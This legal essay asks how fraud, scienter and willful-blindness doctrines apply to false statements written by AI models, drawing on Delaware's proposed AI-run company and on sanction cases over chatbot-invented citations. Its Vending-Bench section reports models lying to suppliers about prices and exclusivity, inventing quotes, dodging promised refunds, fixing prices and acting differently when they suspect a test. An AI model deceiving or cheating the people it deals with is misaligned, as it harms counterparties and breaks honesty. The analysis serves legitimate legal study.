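Delaware, where most of America's largest companies are registered, is considering a new type of company that could make this question unavoidable. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news site, a state committee studying business uses of AI proposed the legislation in June. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented the plan to a national audience in July in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Both are closely involved. John Nay runs Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State.

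An "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, would be a separate legal entity with an AI agent managing its daily business. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its single owner, called a member, would have to give it enough capital but would not otherwise be liable for its debts. The member would lose that protection by underfunding the company or using it to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. AICs would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial, and would have to log their activities and tell the people they deal with about the trial.

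Proving fraud against an AIC could be harder than against an ordinary company, because an AIC might have no human managers whose knowledge a court could attribute to it. Suing the member would require proof of what the member knew or intended. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez do not say whether the AI agent's information would count as the AIC's knowledge. It would make sense to settle this in the statute that creates the new type of company. They do say that consumer-protection law would apply in full, which would help customers wherever that law does not require intent. The log might also show what information the agent had when it made the statement.

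TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the plan. The proposal was still a draft on 19 November, and nobody had introduced it in the state legislature (Quinn, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, 2026).

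## A sales agent that lies and the intent that fraud requires

Delaware's plan would let an AI agent manage a company's daily business. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has given more than 60 models that job in a simulated vending business, and several lied in emails to suppliers to get better prices. A human buyer who sent the same emails to real suppliers could be liable for fraud. The models often had the correct information when they lied, and some wrote down their reasons for misstating it, whereas nothing suggested that ChatGPT had the correct information when it invented an embezzlement suit against Mark Walters.

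### A simulated year of selling snacks

According to the test's own page, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can from a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers online, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and pays a $2 daily fee. Some of the simulated suppliers try to cheat it, and unhappy customers demand refunds. In the instructions, Andon Labs tells the model that it works for a company called Vendings and Stuff, which will judge it "solely on your bank account balance" at the end of the year.

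Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, set a record at the time with an average balance of about $8,018. The test report Anthropic published with the model lists the behaviour that worried Andon Labs, including lies to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' findings, reports that the model told one supplier it was a loyal customer ordering more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had been buying from competitors. The supplier cut its prices by 40%, and the model placed only one more order.

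The refund story is less straightforward. A customer named Bonnie complained about an expired Snickers bar, and the model promised her $3.50. Models like Opus 4.6 write out their reasoning before they act. There, the model considered telling Bonnie that it had processed the payment, rejected this as dishonest, and thought about ignoring her. It then decided to pay, but changed its mind because "every dollar matters". It never paid, and in its review of the year it listed "refund avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars.

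Anthropic pointed out that the instructions also included the phrase "do what it takes to maximize profits", and it advised developers to be more careful with such wording than they had been with earlier models. The phrase neither instructs the model to lie nor discourages lying.

Later models have not become steadily more honest. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception by that model, though it fixed prices with competitors. The next model, Claude Fable 5, told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when the testers tried to make it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 invented bids and ignored complaints. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok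 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models had lied to suppliers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, and it made more money than any of them, averaging $15,515.

One of Opus 5.5's emails makes a good test case. The model was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda, and the supplier had refused its request for a price of $1.00. It then wrote to a competing supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

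These results are weak evidence of how the models would treat real people, because the models often seem to recognise the simulation. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment since customers were "part of the simulation anyway". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable 5.2 suspected a test and doubted that the parties it dealt with were real. An actor who lies to another actor on stage has deceived nobody. But models now deal with real customers in a newer test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where they set up real online businesses that have so far made a handful of sales and no profit.

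### The soda email as a claim for deceit

Suppose Vendings and Stuff were a real company and the second supplier were a real wholesaler that sued over the soda email. The email made a false statement of fact about what the company was paying, and haggling does not excuse that. In *Smith New Court v Scrimgeour Vickers* (1996), a seller persuaded a firm to pay more for a block of shares by inventing rival bidders, and the House of Lords upheld damages of more than £10 million for deceit.

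Bonnie would have a weaker claim than the wholesaler. A broken promise counts as a false statement only if the person making it did not intend to keep it at the time, and the model reasoned about not paying after it made the promise. If the model had promised refunds to fifty customers and paid none of them, a court could infer that it did not intend to keep the later promises when it made them. Bonnie would do better to claim back the price of an expired chocolate bar under sales law, which does not require proof of intent.

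The wholesaler relied on the email when it matched the figure. Its loss depends on what would have happened without the lie. If it would have sold the company 600 sodas at $1.20, the lie cost it $120. If the company would have gone elsewhere rather than pay $1.20, the wholesaler lost nothing and may have gained a customer.

The remaining elements depend on whose statement and whose state of mind the court considers:

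| | Made the statement | Knew it was false or did not care | Meant the wholesaler to rely on it | Can be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Composed it | Apparently, from its records | Apparently | No |
| The developer | No | Knew only that the model sometimes lies | No | Yes |
| The company using the model | Probably, as with Air Canada's chatbot | Nobody there had read the email | Only if the model's aim counts as the company's | Yes |
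| The manager who wrote the instructions | No | Had not read the email | Wanted cheap sodas, by no particular means | Yes |

The wholesaler's difficulty is that only the model fits the first three columns.

The manager has a good defence as long as he set a goal and left the method open. A sales director who tells human staff to do what it takes has not committed fraud when one of them lies, but he has if he told them to mention competing quotes whether or not they exist. The case is harder if the manager read Anthropic's advice and used the wording anyway. He knew of some risk, but Lord Justice Romer observed in an English fraud case that there is no intermediate stage in law between fraud and innocence, so a manager who was merely careless counts as innocent of fraud. The wholesaler would have a much stronger argument if the manager had tested the model on 50 negotiations, found invented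 quotes in 30 of them and then deployed it, because the manager would have expected the next email to contain a lie.

Anthropic, the developer, is less directly connected to the lie. It knew that its models could behave this way and published that fact, but it sent the wholesaler no messages and had no interest in what Vendings and Stuff paid for soda.

The company would have no such defence if a human buyer had sent the email. In *Lloyd v. Grace, Smith & Co* (1912), a solicitors' clerk tricked a widow into signing her property over to him. The House of Lords held that the firm had to compensate her, although the partners knew nothing about the fraud and gained nothing from it. An employer is liable for a fraud its employee commits within his authority, so the claimant needs no evidence of what the directors knew. But this rule makes the employer liable for a wrong that someone else committed,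 and a program cannot commit a wrong because it has no legal duties. Vendings and Stuff used a model instead of a human buyer, so the rule does not make it liable for the email.

### Armstrong v Strain

The wholesaler might try to establish a guilty mind by combining what the remaining people knew and intended. For example, the company's bookkeeper had seen invoices showing that sodas cost $1.35. The English Court of Appeal rejected a similar argument in *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952).

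In 1949 Mr and Mrs Armstrong bought a bungalow for £2,400 from a man named Strain. Strain's estate agent, Skinner, told them that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. Cracks soon appeared. The bungalow had settled four times before, and the trial judge found that no lender could safely have accepted it as security. Skinner did not know this. Strain admitted knowing facts that made Skinner's statement false, but he had not authorised it and did not know that Skinner was making it.

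The trial judge, Devlin, disbelieved some of Strain's evidence and acquitted him of fraud only "with reservations". The Armstrongs then argued that a principal and his agent are one person in law, so Strain's knowledge and Skinner's words together amounted to fraud. Devlin replied that combining two innocent states of mind does not produce a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal agreed, holding that deceit requires actual dishonesty, as *Derry v Peek* had established, and that neither man had been dishonest.

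Devlin had analysed the problem in an article before he became a judge, and the Armstrongs' lawyer quoted it to the Court of Appeal. The article distinguished an "innocent division" between knowledge and statement, as in the bungalow case, from a "fraudulent division", in which the principal deliberately keeps his agent ignorant so that the agent will say something false in good faith. The principal is liable for a fraudulent division. A used-car dealer could create a fraudulent division by removing the accident reports from the files he gives his chatbot, hoping that it will tell customers the cars are sound. The claimant could then rely on the dealer's own guilty mind. The same reasoning should cover a manager who chooses a model that lies over an honest one because the lies get him discounts.

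The bookkeeper is in Strain's position and has no such plan. She knows the true price but does not know that the model is quoting a false one, so the wholesaler cannot use her knowledge to prove deceit.

Lord Justice Singleton added a remark about companies that helps claimants a little. He said that if one officer writes something untrue while many of his colleagues know the facts, a court may well find that the officer did not believe it or did not care whether it was true. Because this is an inference about an officer who could easily have asked his colleagues, it does not help claimants when no officer wrote the statement.

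The soda email also differs from the bungalow sale in a way that helps the wholesaler. In the bungalow sale, Strain knew the facts and Skinner made the statement, whereas a single system held the true soda price and wrote the false one. If a court were willing to treat a model's information as knowledge, it would not need to combine two people's states of mind, and the rule in *Armstrong* would not be an obstacle.

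The court would still have to decide what it means for a model to know something. According to a summary of his trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain*, Devlin distinguished two senses of "know". A man may know a fact because someone once told him and he has "pigeon-holed it somewhere in his brain". In a narrower sense, he knows it only when he is fully conscious of it, and Devlin held that deceit requires this narrower kind of knowledge.

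Andon Labs draws a similar distinction. Because models often misremember prices, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window, the text it can draw on at that moment, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. The context window resembles Devlin's pigeon-hole, since a model can have a price somewhere in a very long text without using it. Only the second condition comes close to his narrower sense. Opus 5.5, for example, had written out how it would calculate a list of false prices, each about 79% of what it had really paid. Researchers can test whether a model also represents such a statement internally as false.

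### Adding up what employees know

American courts have been more willing to combine employees' knowledge, at least for some purposes. The usual authority is *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 federal appeals decision. On 31 occasions, a customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques for smaller sums. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and a second knew another part, the bank knew both. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape liability by doing so.

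But the crime also required the bank to have acted wilfully. For wilfulness, the appeals court relied on evidence that particular employees had known they should file reports and that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty, not on combining different employees' states of mind. The decision is therefore easier to reconcile with *Armstrong* than people sometimes assume. Devlin accepted that one can "add knowledge to knowledge", and denied only that innocent states of mind could be added together to make a dishonest one.

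Under the American doctrine, the wholesaler would count as knowing both what its bookkeeper knew, that sodas cost $1.35, and what its manager knew, that a model was writing to suppliers to negotiate for more of them. It still would not know that the model had quoted $1.00, because no employee knew that.

Some courts do not go even as far as *Bank of New England*. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the government accused a contractor of hiding conflicts of interest from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The trial judge had let the jury combine what different employees knew. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this, because a company could then be liable for a knowing falsehood even if no individual knew enough to recognise that the statement was false.

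### Corporate scienter in securities fraud

The same problem has divided American courts in securities cases, where shareholders often sue over announcements that many people helped write. Federal law requires proof of scienter, and since 1995 a complaint has had to state facts that support a strong inference of it. Judges disagree about whose scienter counts when the defendant is a company.

Suppose a listed vending company lets a model write and publish its news releases. One release states that the company operates 10,000 machines, when it has 1,000. No employee reads the release before the model publishes it. The share price jumps and later collapses.

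In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, considered only the state of mind of the officials who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information or wording for it. Shareholders could not rely on the combined knowledge of all the company's staff. Under that approach, the claim over the news release would probably fail, because the people who supplied the model with information may have given it the right number.

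The Seventh Circuit in Chicago was more flexible in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). Judge Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He wrote that shareholders could allege corporate scienter without naming a guilty individual, because officials who knew better must have approved such a dramatic announcement. The vending shareholders, whose company overstated its size tenfold, could make the same argument. But it assumes that somebody senior reads important announcements, and the company could rebut it by showing that nobody senior read this one.

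That would be hard to prove in court. In American securities law, recklessness generally means an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates an obvious danger of misleading investors. The test is partly objective, and directors who let a model publish the company's figures without any review might well be found reckless. The shareholders could then succeed without showing that anyone knew about this particular release. This test is considerably easier for claimants to meet than the actual malice test that Walters faced.

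Other appeals courts fall between these positions. In a 2014 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Sixth Circuit counted the state of mind of people who had written, reviewed or approved a statement, and also of senior managers who recklessly disregarded or tolerated it afterwards. The last group matters when software publishes a statement before anyone has read it. If the vending company's finance director saw the release that evening and left it online, his state of mind would count.

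In *Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020), the Second Circuit in New York rejected a claim over manufacturers' statements praising the protection their surgical gowns offered. Some employees allegedly knew that the gowns had failed tests, but the complaint did not connect those employees to anyone responsible for the statements. The court accepted that a company's scienter might occasionally be obvious even if the complaint identified no individual who had it. The Supreme Court has not resolved the disagreement.

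### SuperValu and what the defendant thought

A separate statute, the False Claims Act, penalises people who knowingly submit false claims for government money. It defines "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth, and does not require specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court decided how much the defendant's real beliefs matter.

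Two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway, had to report their "usual and customary" prices to government health programmes. They allegedly reported high list prices while selling many drugs to most cash customers at a discount. Safeway allegedly charged $10 for a supply of a cholesterol drug but reported prices as high as $108. The lower courts ruled for the chains because a reasonable person could have read "usual and customary" to mean the list price, whether or not the chains had read it that way. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It looked to what the chains thought when they submitted the claims, and held that an argument their lawyers devised later was no defence if the chains had believed the prices were false.

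Under the ruling, a company that uses a model to write its claims cannot escape liability by finding a reading under which the model's statement was true, if its staff thought at the time that the statement was false. But because the rule depends on what the defendant actually thought, it also protects a company whose staff thought nothing about the claim, unless the claimant can prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard.

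The Court described reckless defendants as people who are conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that their claims are false and submit them anyway. That description does not seem to require knowledge that a particular claim is false. Suppose a clinic uses a model to choose the billing code for each patient's visit. The clinic's manager checks 100 visits that the model coded as complex and finds that the records do not support the code for 30 of them. If she keeps submitting such codes without checking them, she is conscious of a 30% risk each time, and it is hard to see what would justify taking it. If she had found one unsupported code in 1,000, she could reasonably have continued and corrected errors as they came up. The Court left open whether the Act also covers a person who was unaware of a risk so obvious that they should have known about it, which would matter for a clinic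 that never checked its codes.

### No ruling yet on a model's fraud

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether a company had scienter for a false statement that a language model composed. *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over scam advertisements that Meta's AI tool allegedly helped to write, came fairly close, because the investors had to show that Meta knew about the fraud it was accused of aiding. But the judge dismissed the suit on other grounds before they had to prove it.

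Lawyers also use the term "AI fraud" for cases in which people exaggerate what their AI can do. In 2025, for example, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He allegedly told investors that AI completed purchases that workers in the Philippines were making by hand. Such cases raise no new question about scienter, because a person made the statement and prosecutors have to prove what that person knew.

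### Bathaee on opaque models

*The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) gave an early explanation of why claims like the wholesaler's might fail. Courts usually infer a person's intent from what he did and what information he had. Many machine-learning models, such as deep neural networks, spread each decision across so many numbers that even their builders may be unable to say which information produced it. A court therefore cannot work back from a harmful result through the model to what its builder or user wanted. A builder or user who gave the model only a general goal, such as profit, can truthfully say that he neither intended nor foresaw the harm.

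Bathaee proposed a sliding scale rather than strict liability. Courts would keep the ordinary intent tests where a person supervises a model or can understand its decisions, and relax them where a company lets an opaque model act by itself. The proposal is attractive in the soda case because Vendings and Stuff could not use its own lack of supervision as a defence.

But the wholesaler's claim fails because no person knew about the lie, not because the model's reasoning is opaque. Opus 4.6 set out its thoughts about Bonnie's refund in plain English, and Opus 5.5 wrote out its method for producing false prices. Even if a court could read every step of a model's decision and trust that the text was accurate, it would still not find a person who knew about the lie. Opacity has never stopped courts from applying intent tests to human beings either. Judges cannot inspect a car dealer's brain, so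 they look at the invoice he had read and the words he used.

Bathaee could reply that opacity still matters to the people behind the model, since nobody can intend what he cannot predict. That is partly right, but a company can learn to predict a model by watching it, much as an employer learns which salesman exaggerates. Andon Labs ran Opus 5.5 on its own six times, read what it wrote, and discovered that it invents quotes. A company that did the same before using the model to deal with its suppliers would have good reason to expect lies, even if it understood little about how the model works.

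### Ayres and Balkin on risky agents

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs do not have intentions as humans do, so a law that depends on intention could immunise whoever uses them. They propose replacing the search for the program's intention with objective standards, which the law already uses in many places. These standards either hold people to a level of reasonable care or treat them as intending what a reasonable person would expect to follow from their conduct. In a summary for an Oxford law blog, Ayres and Balkin emphasise that responsibility belongs to the people who design, deploy and use the programs, not to the programs themselves.

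Applied to the soda email, this would replace the search for a liar with questions about what Vendings and Stuff did or could have done. Did it test the model before letting it negotiate? Did anyone read a sample of the emails? Could it have told the model to quote only prices that appear on an invoice, and had a program check them? It could also have chosen GPT-6 Astra, which made more money without lying, although a simulated year cost $810 with Astra and $476 with Opus 5.5. This inquiry is much more workable than the one fraud now requires, because the wholesaler could answer these questions with documents and experts and would not have to find a guilty employee.

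Some scholars think AI agents may have intentions in a sense that matters to law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) treat AI agents as a new type of actor, increasingly able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them, and argue for designing agents to obey the law. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) point to experiments in which agents pursued goals persistently and developed strategies nobody had given them. They propose a list of factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional under a particular rule, without making the AI a legal person.

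The more serious objection is that an objective standard treats a lie and a mistake alike. Suppose two companies' models each tell a wholesaler that their company pays $1.00 for a soda. One model misread an invoice, while the other invented the figure to get a discount. If both companies took the same care, Ayres and Balkin would give both wholesalers the same answer. Yet the law treats fraud more severely because it is dishonest. A fraudster usually cannot rely on a contract term limiting his liability, may owe damages for losses he could not have foreseen, and in America may owe punitive damages. If carelessness were enough to trigger these consequences, a company that was only negligent would be penalized as a fraudster. If it were not, a company whose model lies for profit would face lighter penalties than one whose human buyer tells the same lie.

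Ayres and Balkin have the reasonable reply that the people at the two companies behaved identically, so the law has no reason to punish one group more. That seems right about punishment but less convincing about compensation. The second company's model was doing a buyer's job, and its lie got the company cheap sodas. Under *Lloyd*, the company would have had to pay for a human buyer's fraud even if its directors had been careful and honest.

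Gervais and Nay would let a court treat the two alike by attributing the model's lie to the company. American law already has a way to avoid punishing the directors for it. Under § 909 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, which many states follow, an employer owes compensation for an employee's fraud but owes punitive damages only in limited circumstances, such as when a manager authorised the act, approved it afterwards, or recklessly employed someone unfit for the job. A court could apply the same rule to a model. The wholesaler would recover its $120 if it proved that the model had invented the price, but would get punitive damages only if a manager at Vendings and Stuff had wanted the lies, kept the benefit after learning of them, or recklessly put a model with a record of lying in charge of negotiations.

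## Mata v. Avianca and willful blindness to false outputs

A manager who suspects that his company's AI model is sending suppliers false statements could stop reading its emails to avoid finding out. Courts call this willful blindness and treat it as knowledge. They have rarely had to apply the idea to a company that uses AI, but they have often judged lawyers who filed papers citing precedents that a chatbot invented. In those cases a person signed the false statement, so the judge can directly examine what that person believed and when. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023.

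### The invented precedents

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight from El Salvador. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on airline liability. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, but his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a "super search engine". *Mata v Avianca* (Castel, 2023), the opinion that penalised the lawyers, says that he asked for cases supporting his argument, then for more, and that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

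Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca checked the style but read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca told the court that it could not find most of the cases, and listed seven that were missing. LoDuca forwarded Avianca's brief to Schwartz without reading it.

In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying he was on vacation. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, which attached excerpts of the supposed decisions. One excerpt, from *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into a claim by another man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. The lawyers did not admit that ChatGPT had invented any cases until 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

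### Why the later conduct counted for more

Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the law supports it. An opponent who seeks sanctions must first give him 21 days to withdraw the filing, and the judge can then penalise merely unreasonable conduct. When a judge raises the matter himself, as Castel did, the lawyer gets no such opportunity, so the federal appeals court in New York requires proof of subjective bad faith. Castel therefore needed evidence of what each lawyer was thinking.

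Schwartz's original mistake provided little evidence of bad faith. He testified that he had not thought ChatGPT could make up a case, and the judge wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would only have been unreasonable. But by the time of the April affidavit, Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court could not find the cases either, and searched for *Varghese* himself without success. The judge found that these facts alerted him to a high probability that two of the cases did not exist, and that he "consciously avoided confirming that fact". The judge added that if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca challenged the cases, the record "would look quite different". Rule 11 also applies to a lawyer who keeps relying on an earlier filing, so staying silent after a warning was a violation too.

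Schwartz made one check by asking ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it answered yes. In May he presented this answer to the court as reassurance, but in June he said it had confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT responded without regard for the truth. The judge counted the contradiction against him. The check was close to worthless because a source that invents a case can just as easily confirm that it is real. Schwartz knew of free websites where he could have entered the citation.

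The finding against LoDuca fits willful blindness less well. He said it had "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus, and he had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years. If that is true, he lacked the suspicion that the doctrine requires. The judge held that he had consciously avoided the facts by not reading Avianca's brief, even after the court's orders. But the lie about the vacation was better evidence of bad faith, as was the affidavit, which LoDuca swore was true with no basis for doing so. A person who vouches for something he knows he has not examined is dishonest about his grounds, even if he thinks it is probably true. For the same reason, the judge held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith in March, when he signed the brief without any inquiry.

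Castel assessed the lawyers separately because one lawyer's knowledge does not count as another's under Rule 11. But the rule makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations in all but exceptional circumstances, so the firm was jointly liable for the $5,000 penalty without proof that anyone else there had known.

### Ayinde and contempt of court

Two years later, a court of two English judges considered a more serious penalty. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (Sharp, 2025) sets out when a lawyer who cites invented cases may be in contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The lawyer must intend the court to treat the material as genuine, and must either know that it is false or lack an honest belief that it is true. Negligence is not enough. This test is very close to the one for deceit in *Derry v Peek*. It reaches further than willful blindness, because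 a lawyer who has no view about whether a case exists lacks an honest belief in it, even if nothing has made him suspicious.

Sarah Forey, a trainee barrister, had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's claim for temporary housing. The council's solicitor wrote twice to say that nobody could find them. Forey drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". She denied using AI for her research, though she later said that she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. Sharp reasoned that Forey had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and made an untrue sworn denial, and that either would be contempt. The court did not decide which had happened. It referred her to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because of the disputed facts, her inexperience and possible failings by the people who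 trained her.

On the second possibility, the contempt would be the false denial, not the citations. The court did not separately discuss a lawyer who copies cases from a chatbot without caring whether they exist and then admits it. An earlier judge, Ritchie, had found that Forey included the cases "not caring whether they existed or not". That indifference, if proved to the criminal standard, should be enough for contempt by itself.

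The court heard *Ayinde* together with a case about a solicitor, Abid Hussain, who had copied legal research from his client. The client had used AI tools, among other sources. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and one invented decision bore the name of the judge hearing the application. Sharp took this as a sign that Hussain had not known, since a deliberate deception of that kind "was always going to fail". In *St. Amant*, the U.S. Supreme Court treated a wildly improbable story as possible evidence of recklessness. Here the improbability helped the lawyer, because the judge was certain to notice the invented case. The same reasoning would be less helpful to someone who posts an absurd accusation for strangers to read.

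A warning did not automatically prove knowledge either. Forey's instructing solicitor, Victor Amadigwe, had received the council's letters but said he thought the citations contained only minor errors. The court called his response inadequate and referred him to his regulator, but found no basis to suspect that he had deliberately misled anyone.

### Carelessness and bad faith by late 2026

Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who keeps a database of such decisions, had found 2,334 worldwide by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, which Charlotin attributes largely to better models. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work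 Against Real Court Records*. The totals do not show anyone's state of mind. Lee (2026) warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that an entry in his British collection does not establish that anyone acted dishonestly, or even used AI.

A state appeals court in Dallas explicitly distinguished carelessness from dishonesty. It found that a lawyer had not intended to deceive, but had failed to verify her citations and then failed to explain or correct them after her opponent's brief, the Texas Lawbook reports. The court ordered her to take eight hours of training and pay $2,500 towards the other side's fees. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ordered another lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had not verified an AI-drafted brief and had not been forthcoming about it. According to Legal Newsline, she first denied using AI,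 then said she had used it only to tidy her prose; its report suggests she might have avoided the penalty by being candid.

Other judges define bad faith differently. Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $1,500 Sanction Over Fabricated Cites* (2026) describes an April ruling in which a federal judge in Albany treated a lawyer's failure to keep fabricated cases out of his brief as bad faith in itself. If that became the general rule, bad faith would mean little more than carelessness. The best argument for it is that every lawyer has now heard about invented cases. Chief Judge Elrod wrote in *Fletcher*, in a passage reprinted by TheNigeriaLawyer, that ignorance of the risk is certainly no longer an excuse. But as in *Walters*, knowing that chatbots sometimes err is different from doubting a particular answer.

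Judges will have less need to infer what a lawyer was thinking if a rule specifies exactly what the lawyer must do. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, reported in November that the 10th Circuit now requires a human to review every filing that uses AI.

### The two-part test in Global-Tech

The U.S. Supreme Court set out the requirements for willful blindness in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a fryer from the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked an American patent lawyer whether it was free to sell its version, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's (Foley, *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringment*). SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew it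 was encouraging others to infringe a patent.

The Court held that willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant (1) subjectively believes there is a high probability that a fact exists, and (2) takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact. Pentalpha met both parts, and keeping the lawyer ignorant was clearly a deliberate action of this kind. The Court intended the test to be stricter than recklessness, so merely ignoring a known risk does not meet it. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that willful blindness is not knowledge and that the Court had no good reason to substitute one for the other.

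A claimant needs both parts where a statute requires actual knowledge. In fraud and defamation, the first is often enough, because a speaker who thinks a statement is very probably false is already reckless. The second part is still useful evidence against a defendant who denies having had any doubts, because people rarely take steps to avoid an answer they expect to like.

### Three people who repeat a chatbot's story

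Suppose a chatbot invents a story that a local caterer was prosecuted after 30 wedding guests got food poisoning, and adds a link. A bride, a wedding planner and a blogger all repeat the story.

The bride believes the story and emails it to a friend. She does not suspect it is false, so she is neither willfully blind nor reckless. In most American states the caterer, as a private claimant, could still sue her for negligence. Marc Fuller, a lawyer, argues in the Dallas Bar Association's magazine Headnotes (2026) that claims against people who repeat AI output fit existing law more naturally than claims against developers. He says courts have not yet decided what negligence and actual malice mean in such cases. A jury would probably expect less checking from a bride writing to a friend than from a newspaper.

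The planner wonders whether the chatbot made the story up, does not open the link, and tells her clients anyway. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that the story is false, she does not meet the first part of the test. If she thinks it is very probably false, she meets that part and is already reckless, and whether she is also willfully blind depends on why she didn't open the link. Being too busy is not a deliberate action to avoid the truth. Leaving the link closed because she expects to find nothing there, and wants to keep steering clients to another caterer, comes much closer. Castel treated LoDuca's failure to read a brief as conscious avoidance, which weakens the argument a defendant could make that not clicking is an omission and not an "action".

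The blogger has received a letter from the caterer, enclosing a court clerk's confirmation that no such prosecution exists. If he reads it, believes it and repeats the story, he knows the story is false, and the willful blindness doctrine isn't needed to prove it. If he reads it and sincerely thinks it is forged, he does not know the story is false, though a jury may not believe him. He is willfully blind if he guesses what the envelope contains, throws it away unopened and then publishes the story again. If he only leaves his old post online, American courts generally look at his state of mind when he published it and do not treat each later day as a new publication.

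A person who ignores warnings can expect much less sympathy from a court. The National Law Review describes a New York case in which a lawyer kept filing unchecked AI-generated citations despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. Judge Failla found bad faith and entered judgment against his client without a trial.

An American who copies the story onto a website may have a separate defence. Section 230 protects a "user" of an online service, as well as its provider, from liability for information that someone else supplied. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied it to a woman who reposted another person's article. If the developer counts as the author of a chatbot's answer, a user who pastes the answer unchanged could claim the same protection. The caterer might reply that the user helped to create the answer by writing the prompt. That argument would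 be stronger if the prompt suggested the accusation. No court appears to have decided this. The defence would not cover someone who printed the story in a newspaper.

### A developer that avoids finding out

Now suppose the caterer sues the chatbot's developer and seeks punitive damages, which require her to prove actual malice. She discovers that the developer has never measured how often its model makes false statements about real people, deletes its logs, and ignores complaints.

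| Fact | Does it show belief that the story was probably false? | Does it show a deliberate step to avoid learning this? |
|---|---|---|
| No measurement | Not by itself | Yes, if someone refused a test for fear of the result |
| Deleted logs | Very little | Possibly, depending on when and why the developer deleted them |
| Complaints read and ignored | Yes, if they concerned the same story and gave good evidence | No, but she does not need it |
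| Complaints left unread | Only if someone guessed what they said | Yes, if someone arranged for nobody to read them |

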